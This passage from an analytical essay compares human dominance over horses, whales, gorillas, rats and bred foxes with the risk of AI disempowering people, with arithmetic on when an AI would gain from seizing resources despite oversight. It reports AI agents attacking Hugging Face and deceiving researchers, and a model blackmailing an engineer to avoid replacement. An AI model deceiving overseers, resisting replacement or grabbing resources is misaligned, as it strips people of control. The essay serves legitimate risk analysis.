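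But greater capability also makes it easier to find a substitute. Mutual benefit lasts only if the weaker party supplies something that the stronger party wants and can't get more cheaply elsewhere. The stronger party also has to recognise this, and people recognised what bees supply only after they understood pollination. If somebody built a cheap machine that pollinated crops better than bees, farmers would have less reason to protect bees. Horses and farmers also benefited each other until about 1918, but only the farmers could decide when to end the arrangement.

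### Institutions that no longer need people

Farmers stopped using horses because they had an alternative in the tractor, a machine with no goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments could come to treat people in much the same way, without any AI system trying to seize control.

According to this argument, institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Companies pay workers because they need their labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Even cultures depend on people, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it does not spread easily. AI systems that work, fight, give advice and produce most of what people read and watch would reduce all these forms of dependence at once.

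Each step could look sensible. A company automates because its competitors have. The government gets more of its revenue from a few AI companies and less from wages, so it pays more attention to those companies. Officials let AI systems draft laws because the systems do it faster and better. Citizens who object can still protest and vote, but a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers. Each change makes the next one easier, and people lose influence without any single moment when they clearly gave it up.

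Tom Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax their earnings. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings. Davidson therefore expects the main danger to be misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power among a few people. He guesses that each of these is ten times as likely as AI systems that do what their makers want disempowering all humans.

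Jan Kulveit answers objections of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says people will lose economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will need people less, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it. When he raises doubts about culture, they go back to economics or government. Each reply is reasonable alone, but all three protections depend on people being useful, so they could weaken together.

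Suppose each of the three protections has a 70% chance of holding, and any one of them would be enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If they all hold or all fail together, that chance is only 70%. Kulveit's point makes the protections less reassuring than they look when counted separately, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but most of them could still lose it. He agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, and that owners and officials might end up with the power. Capital protects those who own enough of it. Somebody who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but in a fully automated economy they would depend entirely on the state or on charity.

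Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that capable AI could help. Kulveit doubts that it would, because a company or government will probably have built the most capable systems, so they will serve its interests. By then, Kulveit argues, weaker AI will already have changed those interests.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, that the paper describes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and they may start long before the technology arrives because they expect it. The gap is real, and this ability to anticipate and resist is another difference between people and horses, which couldn't see what tractors meant for them. But Jedlička expects such resistance to bring serious social conflict, and people could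 lose it, especially if they start it after employers and armies have stopped needing them.

### Would votes and property outlast usefulness?

Retired people show that someone can stop working and keep their property, income and vote. But workers support pensions out of self-interest as well as kindness, since most expect to retire one day and have parents who already have. If AI did nearly all the work, no large group of workers would be left with both the power to protect everyone else and a personal reason to do it.

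The British monarchy shows that legal power can outlast real power by centuries. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it spends them. If people kept the formal right to approve decisions that AI systems made and carried out, they might end up in a similar position. But the monarchy lost its power partly because its opponents had more force, not simply because it had become less useful. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and James II fled when a rival invaded with support from much of the country's elite.

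That history suggests that people can keep political power without being economically useful, as long as they control enough force. At present, a government that wanted to cancel elections or confiscate savings would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some might refuse. Machines that did those jobs would remove that check unless the law, and the people able to switch the machines off, kept them under broad public control.

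So people would probably keep their votes and property for a while after they stopped being economically useful, but these protections wouldn't last indefinitely by themselves. People would be much safer if they secured shares in AI companies, a guaranteed income and public control of automated forces while employers and governments still needed them. They can bargain for these things, which horses couldn't do even in 1918, when farmers depended on them most, but their position will be weaker if they wait until their work has lost its value.

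## Whales, mountain gorillas and rats: what limits human power over animals

A horse that was no longer useful survived only if its owner kept feeding it. Wild animals that people have no use for, or would like to be rid of, survive either because people could destroy them but choose not to, or because people have tried and failed. Whales and mountain gorillas survive mainly for the first reason, and rats for the second. Either protection can end if the stronger party changes its mind or invents a better method of killing.

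### How whalers emptied the oceans

According to *The Status of Endangered Whales*, whalers had hunted the North Atlantic grey whale to extinction by the early 1700s, long before they had engines. Blue and fin whales were mostly too fast for sailing ships, but engines, exploding harpoons and factory ships later let whalers hunt every species.

Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko published the first full count of the industrial whale catch in 2014. Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 2.05 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, according to Clapham's summary, *New paper on global whaling totals*. Fin whales (874,068) and sperm whales (761,523) made up more than half of the total. The true number is higher, because some wounded whales escaped and died later.

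When one whale species became scarce, whalers hunted another, so they could go on killing the rare species whenever they came across it. Mammoth hunters could do the same because they could also live on deer and fish.

Whalers can sometimes earn more by hunting a species to extinction, even though an extinct species is worth nothing to them. Suppose a population of whales would sell for $100 million if whalers killed all of it today, and that it grows by 3% a year. Killing only the yearly growth brings in $3 million a year. Killing every whale and investing the money at 5% brings in $5 million a year. So even a company with sole rights to the whales would earn more by wiping them out.

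This calculation leaves out the cost of finding the last few whales, which might lead the company to stop earlier. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay (2004) studied a real case, the eastern Arctic bowhead whales that Dutch crews hunted. They found that rules designed only to maximise the whalers' profits could have saved the bowheads under common assumptions in fisheries models, but that those assumptions were implausible. Even far-sighted self-interest is therefore not a dependable source of restraint.

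### Why most whaling stopped

The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, rejected a proposed ten-year halt to commercial whaling in 1972, when it had 14 members. By 1982 it had 37 members, and they voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* attributes the Commission's conservation measures of those years to the new members. Several of the main whaling countries were outvoted rather than persuaded that whaling was wrong.

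Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, suggest that economics did more than the moratorium on commercial whaling to save the whales. The timing supports them. The catch peaked at as many as 72,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, and the decades of heaviest killing were over by 1975. By then whales were scarce, and petroleum and vegetable oils could replace whale oil for most uses.

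But substitutes for whale oil hadn't been enough to save whales before. *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes how American whaling declined in the last three decades of the 19th century, when the market for oil was weak. Most of the killing came later, because new ships made whaling cheaper and manufacturers found new uses for the oil, such as margarine.

Economics explains the fall in whale catches better than it explains why whaling stayed small. Humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell from about 27,000 to about 450 in the 1950s, and had recovered to about 25,000 by 2019. Minke whales have largely recovered too. If only scarcity had held whalers back, we would expect them to return along with the whales. Norway, Iceland and Japan have kept hunting, but they take hundreds of whales a year, not tens of thousands. Few people now want whale meat, so this isn't a clean test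 of the moratorium. Still, the 40 years since the ban suggest that scarcity and substitutes made whaling small enough to ban, and that changed values, in the form of public opposition, helped to keep it small.

The ban on commercial whaling is weaker than its reputation suggests. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set catch limits to zero, but also state that the rule "will be kept under review" and that other limits may replace it. Any member can exempt itself by objecting within 90 days, as Norway did. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

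A country could also cheat by underreporting its catch. The Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales in the 20th century and never reported 178,811 of them. By 1986 it had declared 2,710 humpbacks from the Southern Hemisphere, but its fleets had killed nearly 18 times as many, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) reports that the Soviet Union declared 11 North Pacific right whales and killed 762. Only about 30 of these right whales remained in the eastern North Pacific in 2012. The Soviet economy had little need for the whales, but state planners gave the fleets production targets and the crews met them.

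North Atlantic right whales numbered only about 380 in 2024, although nobody has hunted them commercially for decades. Ships hit them and fishing gear entangles them, and this unintended harm has kept them close to extinction.

### What it took to save mountain gorillas

Many whale populations recovered once people stopped killing them. Mountain gorillas needed much more help, because they live in two small forests surrounded by densely populated farmland.

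CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reports 242 gorillas in the Virunga mountains in 1981, 480 in 2010 and 604 in the next census. The population grew by about 2.7% a year, the same rate at which western lowland gorillas declined between 2005 and 2013. The other population, in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, numbered 459 in 2018. The combined total of 1,063 is still the latest published figure, according to the International Gorilla Conservation Programme's *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025). The programme is now leading a new count in Bwindi, which produced the preliminary increase that Xinhua reported, but the final result isn't out yet.

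Guschanski warns in *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that the totals may be inaccurate, and another estimate for 1981 is 254 instead of 242. Neither problem would turn the growth in the Virungas into a decline.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) explains what caused this growth. Ordinary conservation tries to reduce the harm people do, for example through patrols and law enforcement. "Extreme" conservation adds direct help for individual animals. In the Virungas, a team guards each habituated group (one that has grown used to people) throughout the day, and vets treat gorillas with life-threatening injuries or illnesses. The other gorillas get only ordinary protection.

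Between 1967 and 2008, the number of mountain gorillas habituated to humans grew by 4.1% a year, after correcting for animals that moved between groups, while the number of unhabituated gorillas fell by 0.7% a year. Vets treated 42 gorillas for snare wounds, and all but one survived. They treated another 42 for respiratory disease, and 36 recovered. If every gorilla the vets treated had died, the habituated groups would have grown by only 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore accounts for at most 1.9 points of the 4.8-point gap, or about 40%. Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to better protection from poachers.

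Nobody chose at random which gorillas to habituate, so some other difference between the groups could have contributed. Robbins and colleagues checked food supply and chance, the most obvious other explanations, and found that neither made much difference.

Protecting the gorillas takes many people. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, or over 225 people for fewer than 400 gorillas. These staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year. The Itombwe reserve has 40 staff, fewer than one per 100 square kilometres.

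Tourism pays for much of the work of protecting mountain gorillas. Nearly 20,000 people visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Communities near the parks receive a share, which gives them a reason to want gorillas nearby. Robbins and colleagues think the gorillas came through the region's wars partly because all sides recognised the value of this income, and partly because local people don't traditionally eat gorillas. People therefore protect the gorillas only partly out of kindness. Like working horses, mountain gorillas are safer while they earn money, so they would be less safe if tourists lost interest.

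Tourists can also infect the gorillas they visit. Visitors are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, but an assessment in Uganda and Rwanda found gaps in how staff enforce the visiting rules (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026).

Even where protection has succeeded, people still decide where the gorillas live. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) quotes a local conservationist who points out that the gorilla population is growing but its forest isn't. In parts of the Virungas, encounters between gorilla groups have become up to six times as frequent, according to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*, and fights during these encounters can kill males and infants. More land would probably help, but farmers already occupy it.

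### Why the same restraint failed Grauer's gorillas

Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo, the mountain gorillas' closest relatives, also have legal protection. The IUCN compared the two subspecies in its first Green Status assessment of eastern gorillas, which measures how close a species is to full recovery across its original range. A score of 100% would mean viable populations throughout that range, playing their normal part in the ecosystem. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports scores of 15% for Grauer's gorillas and 25% for mountain gorillas, so even mountain gorillas, the great success of ape conservation, are a long way from recovery.

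The trends differ more than the scores. Grauer's gorillas have declined by about 60% in roughly 20 years. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre et al., 2016) reports an 87% decline in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the subspecies' stronghold. Its estimate of 3,800 surviving Grauer's gorillas in total turned out to be too low. In one valley in Itombwe, surveys found 211 gorillas in 1996 and 73 in 2020, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe.

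Grauer's gorillas outnumber mountain gorillas by more than six to one, which makes them harder to protect. Their range covers about 19,700 square kilometres, so guarding it as heavily as the Virungas would take nearly 10,000 people, in a region where militias control some of the forest. Robbins and colleagues note that extreme conservation is most practical when the remaining animals are few and easy to find. It can rescue a nearly extinct species, but it is much less useful for keeping a large population from declining that far.

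Gorillas can still be protected during war. Their numbers have stayed fairly stable for two decades in the Oku reserve, which local communities manage, and in the Nkuba Conservation Area. Local protection seems to have been decisive there, as guards were for lowland gorillas.

### Pests that people can't get rid of

Rats benefit from hardly any restraint. People poison, trap and gas them, and they still live in almost every city.

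Rats are hard to remove because a few survivors can rebuild the population. On Henderson, an uninhabited South Pacific island of 37 square kilometres, rats eat seabird chicks, so in 2011 conservationists dropped about 75 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters. They killed more than 99.8% of the rats. Genetic evidence suggests that 60 to 80 survived out of 50,000 to 100,000, and within a few years the island had as many rats as before.

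A population has to double about nine and a half times to grow from 70 animals to 50,000. Rats would take less than two and a half years if their population doubled every three months. Gorillas that increased by 4.1% a year, as the best-protected mountain gorillas did, would need more than 160 years. Fast breeding also helps a species evolve resistance. Rats that could survive the poison warfarin appeared in Scotland within about a decade of its introduction.

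Killing almost all the rats therefore achieves very little, and the last few are the most expensive to find. Conservationists have killed every rat on hundreds of other islands, including South Georgia, which is much larger than Henderson. On a continent, they would also have to stop rats from moving in from the next district.

People eradicated smallpox even though the virus multiplied faster than rats and was too small to see. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The virus had weaknesses that rats don't have. It infected only humans, so it couldn't survive in wild animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The known remaining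 stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments could destroy them whenever they chose, so the virus now survives because people allow it to, and no longer because they are unable to eliminate it.

A better method can also make the last survivors easier to eliminate. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. The female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring. Suppose an area has a million females and a million fertile males, and the population would otherwise stay constant. If a factory releases 2 million sterile males in each generation, only a third of the females mate with a fertile male at first, and the next generation has about 333,000 females. The same release then outnumbers the fertile males six to one, and the following generations have about 48,000 females, then 1,100,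 then fewer than one. The campaign becomes more effective as the flies become rarer, whereas poisoning becomes less effective.

The United States and its neighbours used this method to drive the screwworm back to eastern Panama by the early 2000s. They had to keep releasing sterile flies there because the species survived in South America. The screwworm began spreading north again in 2023 and reached Mexico in 2024.

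Humans have some of these defences. There are more than 8 billion of them, spread over every continent, and finding the last few thousand would be very hard. But people are large, need a lot of food and breed slowly. Even a population growing by 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Most people also live in cities that depend on a few power stations, ports and water systems.

More importantly, a species can have these defences against extermination and still be disempowered. New York's rats have survived every campaign against them without gaining any control over the city. Being hard to exterminate would likewise help humanity survive, but it wouldn't keep people in charge, because an AI system that wanted factories and electricity could take them without finding everyone living in the mountains.

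### When restraint is reliable

Survival without control is still worth a great deal. Mountain gorillas can feed, play and raise their young, while the North Atlantic grey whale is extinct. People have more control to lose than gorillas did, but if an equally attentive protector kept listening to them, they could at least explain what they wanted and might one day recover some of that control.

The restraint would also have to hold when the stronger party had much to gain by abandoning it. Most countries gave up whaling after it had become a small and declining business, so we can learn little from their example about such cases. AI systems might find it easy to leave people alone while there was plenty of land and energy for everyone, but harder when people occupied something the systems could use.

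An AI that avoided deliberately attacking humans wouldn't necessarily be safe for them. Humans no longer hunt North Atlantic right whales but still kill them by hitting them with ships and entangling them in fishing ropes. An AI would likewise have to care about the side effects of its work and change its plans to avoid them. If there were many powerful systems, they would all need this restraint, or those that had it would need to be able to stop the rest. In whaling, one Soviet fleet could undo the restraint of several other countries, and scientists discovered how many whales it had really caught only after the whaling had ended.

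Developers can try to give AI systems suitable values, which nobody could do with whalers. But they would still need to tell a system that chooses not to harm people from one that can't yet do so. Crews in sailing ships left most blue whales alone because they couldn't catch them. Anyone who mistook this for restraint would have failed to predict that whalers would hunt blue whales once they had engines.

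## Machines without an evolutionary past: does dominance need evolved drives?

In every case so far, the stronger party was human, and humans inherited hunger, fear and a concern for status from ancestors who competed for food, territory and mates. Gorillas inherited much the same drives from their ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, so some people conclude that AI won't want to rule anyone, while others conclude that it won't care about people.

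### Intelligence without ambition

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the reassuring argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors, who used intelligence to gain rank and leave more offspring. But intelligence is only a means to a goal. Natural selection supplied the goals of survival and reproduction, and built them into even the simplest animals as instincts. AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. (That could change if competition among AI systems began to select for survival, as the biologists whom Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) answers have warned.)

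Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance is associated with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, but males sometimes fight over them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already distinguished intelligence from motivation in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". *The Selfish Machine* applies this distinction to Russell's gorilla problem. Natural selection made both humans and gorillas, and most organisms will destroy a rival if they can get away with it. A machine with a different origin would need some other reason to do so.

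This seems right about the wish to dominate, since being able to plan or prove theorems doesn't include a wish to give orders. But the evidence from elephants and orangutans is about rank within a species, and humans didn't gain power over gorillas by seeking rank among them. Logging companies build roads because timber sells, and people who bought margarine made from whale oil helped pay for whaling whether or not they had any wish to dominate whales.

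In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Planes have no appetite for cattle, but airports drive birds away from runways because birds endanger aircraft, and the staff who do this needn't dislike birds.

### Power as a means

A system with no evolved drives still has a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

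In September 2026, Hinton gave the example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Still, Hinton thinks that even a benevolent system, if much smarter than people, would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

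The animal cases support this reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun. Farmers clear forest where apes live, and ship crews hit right whales, without any wish to rule these animals. The Soviet whaling fleets are an even closer match because they killed whales to meet production targets. Hinton describes current AI systems in similar terms: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

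The people who displaced other species had evolved drives. A farmer clears land to feed a family, and a whaler works for pay. Their example can't show that something without drives would expand. Tractors had no drives, and they replaced horses only because farmers kept buying them. An AI system would need a goal in place of these drives, either one that people give it or one that it picks up in training.

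AI agents can attack and deceive in pursuit of a goal that people set, without having a survival instinct. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma reports that the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They learned to collaborate, and they deceived the researchers to hide what they did. The incident isn't evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, since the deception may only have served their task.

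How much a system gains from power depends on how long its goal takes to achieve. Suppose a system could finish a job in *T* days with the computers it has, or spend 10 days doubling its computers and then work twice as fast. The second plan takes 10 + *T*/2 days, so it is faster only if the job would otherwise take more than 20 days.

The goal also has to be ambitious enough to justify the risk that people notice and stop the system. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of completing a modest task by permitted means, and a 99% chance if it first seizes extra resources and nobody intervenes. Seizing them improves its overall chance of success only if the chance of intervention is below 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%. If the goal is so ambitious that the chances are 10% and 60%, a system that cared about nothing else would seize the resources as long as the chance of intervention was below 83%.

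Customers want AI that can take on long projects, which pushes developers towards systems with more to gain from power. But a long project with a budget and a deadline is still a limited goal.

In 2015 Pinker considered part of this worry, that an AI could be so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would override others, such as human safety. He answered that AI was progressing so slowly that engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards, as they had for table saws and food processors. This argument doesn't depend on evolution, but it has held up poorly. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which happened after the company had added safeguards in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

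### Care evolved too

If natural selection gave people their wish to dominate, it also gave them their capacity for friendship. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025) why training might not produce anything similar.

Among our ancestors, people who looked like good friends were more likely to survive and succeed. The human genome's 3 billion or so DNA bases hold only about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, which is too little for a complete guide to when friendliness helps and when betrayal is safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a simpler way to make them look friendly. Honesty may have begun similarly, because people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie would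 work.

Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers directly rather than through a genome. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of these numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Such a model can store a huge variety of friendly conversation without having any concern for the person it is talking to. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training also favours simple solutions, but they think natural selection favours them much more strongly.

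They don't think developers could solve this by raising AI systems in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes. Evolution probably wouldn't produce the same feelings twice, and most animals don't have them. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

This is a good reason not to expect care to appear automatically, but it doesn't show that training can't produce it. The comparison of sizes is crude, since the model also has to store chemistry, French and much else. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that biologists are still guessing at how human kindness evolved. As they say, that makes the process hard to reproduce, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a small genome was essential to it.

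### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton wants people to build care into AI deliberately. At the August 2025 conference, he said the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

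Hinton explained the example of maternal instincts further in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that mothers evolved to find their baby's crying unbearable, and that hormones reward them for looking after the baby. He argued that an AI with similar instincts could rewrite its own code but wouldn't remove them, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off theirs, because they know the child would suffer. Hinton conceded that a "rogue AI mother" might still appear, and thought that only other AI mothers could control it.

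He has since expressed more doubt that such care would last. At a science festival in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive a system's changes to its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He still thought they had to try, and said that if AI systems don't really care about people, "we're toast". In November he said that people weren't putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI, according to Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

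Hinton's example of a mother and baby proves less than he needs. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. It influences how well she looks after it and hardly anything else, so it is disempowered even if it is happy. Babies gain power as they grow up, but people might never catch up with AI. A baby also has this influence only over adults who already care about it. Unrelated male gorillas, for example, sometimes kill infants despite their cries.

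Hinton accepts much of this. "We are the babies," he told Zhao. He expects the leaders of technology companies to resist the idea because they assume that humans must stay in control. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, also rejects the idea. She told CNN that nobody should have to give up their dignity and that AI should preserve human agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

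*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the danger that a caring AI could spoil people and make them passive. Good caregiving aims to help someone become able to care for others and take an active part in life, so an AI that did everything for people would be a bad caregiver, however devoted. The paper also notes that care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation too. Developers would therefore have to decide what an AI should care about as well as how much.

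Other critics doubt that a machine can care at all. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He argues that they could at best simulate it, and that the simulation might fail when incentives changed. His worry about incentives is the more serious one because it concerns the machine's behaviour, and a machine that reliably protected people would keep them safe whether or not it felt anything. The article also calls the maternal metaphor sexist and "maternal instinct" a culturally loaded idea that fits real mothers poorly.

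*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) addresses that worry by requiring care to come before the machine's own reward. If a system merely subtracted 1,000 points for harming a person, it would harm somebody to carry out a plan that earned 1,001. Under the paper's rule, no reward, however large, should justify crossing the boundary that care sets. That boundary is hard to place because almost every useful action carries some tiny risk to somebody. A system that refused all such risks could do almost nothing useful, while one that accepted small risks might accept a great many of them.

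### Motives from human writing

In June 2026, Hinton said that AI systems are very like us, in an interview that 听雨 (2026) summarises in *Hinton吹哨了*. In October, he said that people are "creating alien beings", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Both descriptions are partly right. AI systems have no childhood, body or family, but developers train language models to predict what people write, and people often write about ambition, jealousy, loyalty and love.

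Natural selection may therefore influence AI indirectly, through the writing of people who evolved. This weakens Zador and LeCun's argument, which assumes that AI can't acquire evolved motives because it didn't evolve. It also makes it easier to imagine AI that cares, because human writing contains many examples of care. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting a feeling doesn't require having it, just as a model doesn't need to be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say.

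That reply doesn't address what happens when a model acts. Someone who plays a blackmailer on stage harms nobody, but a model that writes a blackmailer's emails and can send them is dangerous whatever its inner state. Egan mentions a case from 2025 in which an AI model learned from an email that an engineer was having an affair and tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced.

The model may have resisted replacement so that it could keep working on its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts, or it may have been imitating what people in its position do in stories. Zador and LeCun complained that science fiction had made it almost a law of nature that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do anything to survive. Such stories are now in models' training data. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by telling a model that its replacement will pursue exactly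 the same goal. If it still resisted, imitation would be the more likely explanation, because its goal would give it little reason to resist.

AI systems have no kin to favour. Calling them a "species" can mislead as much as calling them "alien", because it suggests that they are relatives who will side with each other against people. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* argues that AI has less reason to resemble us than a tiger or a grizzly bear does, except where people have shaped it to. That exception is large for systems that learn from human writing. They might be cruel or kind in familiar ways, and which of these motives guides their behaviour depends on what developers do after training them to predict text.

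### Electricity, chips and land

AI systems have no use for human bodies, so they would have no reason to hunt people as people hunt gorillas for meat, which is the most widespread threat to gorillas. But AI systems do need electricity, chips, cooling and space for their machines. At first they would compete with people for existing power stations and chip factories. People need those chips for hospitals, water systems and phones.

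Over a longer period, AI systems could build more of what they need in places that people hardly use. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. If AI systems used 50 gigawatts, the output of 50 large power stations, they would need about 5,000 square kilometres of solar farms. That is about 0.05% of the Sahara, where little of the land is farmed.

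The answer changes if demand keeps growing, as it could for a machine whose goal always benefits from more computing. Such a goal has no natural stopping point, unlike human hunger, which stops after a meal. If demand doubled every two years, the solar panels would cover the Sahara after about 22 years and all the land on Earth after about 30. Real growth would run into other shortages first, and nuclear power needs far less land. But the calculation shows how quickly abundant space might give way to direct competition.

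Different needs can also make the stronger party less careful. People who poison a river kill the fish but also lose their own drinking water, which gives them a reason to stop. Machines don't need food or breathable air, and oxygen corrodes them. An AI system that didn't care about people would have no selfish reason to preserve farmland or a mild climate once it could run its power stations and factories without human workers. People don't compete with gorillas for wild herbs, but that has done very little to protect gorillas.

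The lack of an evolutionary past is a good reason to doubt that AI would conquer people for the sake of ruling them, unless it learned that ambition from human writing. It doesn't make AI less likely to harm people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, and it removes a source of restraint, because the people who campaigned for whales had evolved a capacity for sympathy. Overall, it weakens the comparison with gorillas only slightly. It is a stronger reason not to infer AI's goals from those of humans and apes, since AI's goals depend so much on the ones people give it.

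## Domesticated animals and trained AI: what deliberate design changes

Carlsmith doubts the comparison with apes mainly because people choose the data, goals and methods that shape an AI system. In a footnote, he leaves open whether this control will be good enough to get the results people want.

Domestication is the clearest case of one species deliberately shaping another, so it gives some idea of what such control can achieve and how it goes wrong. Gorillas and whales offer no such evidence, because the people who endangered them, unlike breeders, weren't trying to change the animals' character.

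### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for a single trait, tameness. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, his team bred only from the foxes that were friendly towards an experimenter, such as those that whined and wagged their tails, which were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females.

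Most of the original foxes were afraid of people, aggressive towards them, or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, most foxes sought human contact. According to The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019), Belyaev wrote in 1979 that this change took no more than ten generations and that the foxes licked people's hands and faces like dogs.

The breeder's equation shows why such strict selection can work so fast. In each generation the average changes by

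R = h²S

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and *h²* is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females 1.40, which makes *S* about 1.73. If *h²* were one third, each generation would be about 0.58 standard deviations tamer than the last. Ten generations would add nearly six, so the average fox would be tamer than any of the original 130.

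As Belyaev had predicted, the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and unusual coats, although nobody had selected for these traits. The experiment became the standard evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that domesticated animals share. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's animals to eastern Canada. They probably came from a fur farm on Prince Edward Island, ScienceAlert reports, and Canadian farmers were already trying to produce white-spotted pelts. Most of the change in the foxes' skulls also seems to have happened before Belyaev's selection began. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) replies that domesticated animals do share a small core of traits, but agrees there is little evidence that the same genes cause all of them.

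This criticism is much more damaging to the claims about ears and tails than to the claim about behaviour. Still, *Being a Dog* reports that farmers had already selected the Canadian foxes for docility over more than 50 generations, so ten generations is too low an estimate of how long it takes to tame a wild animal.

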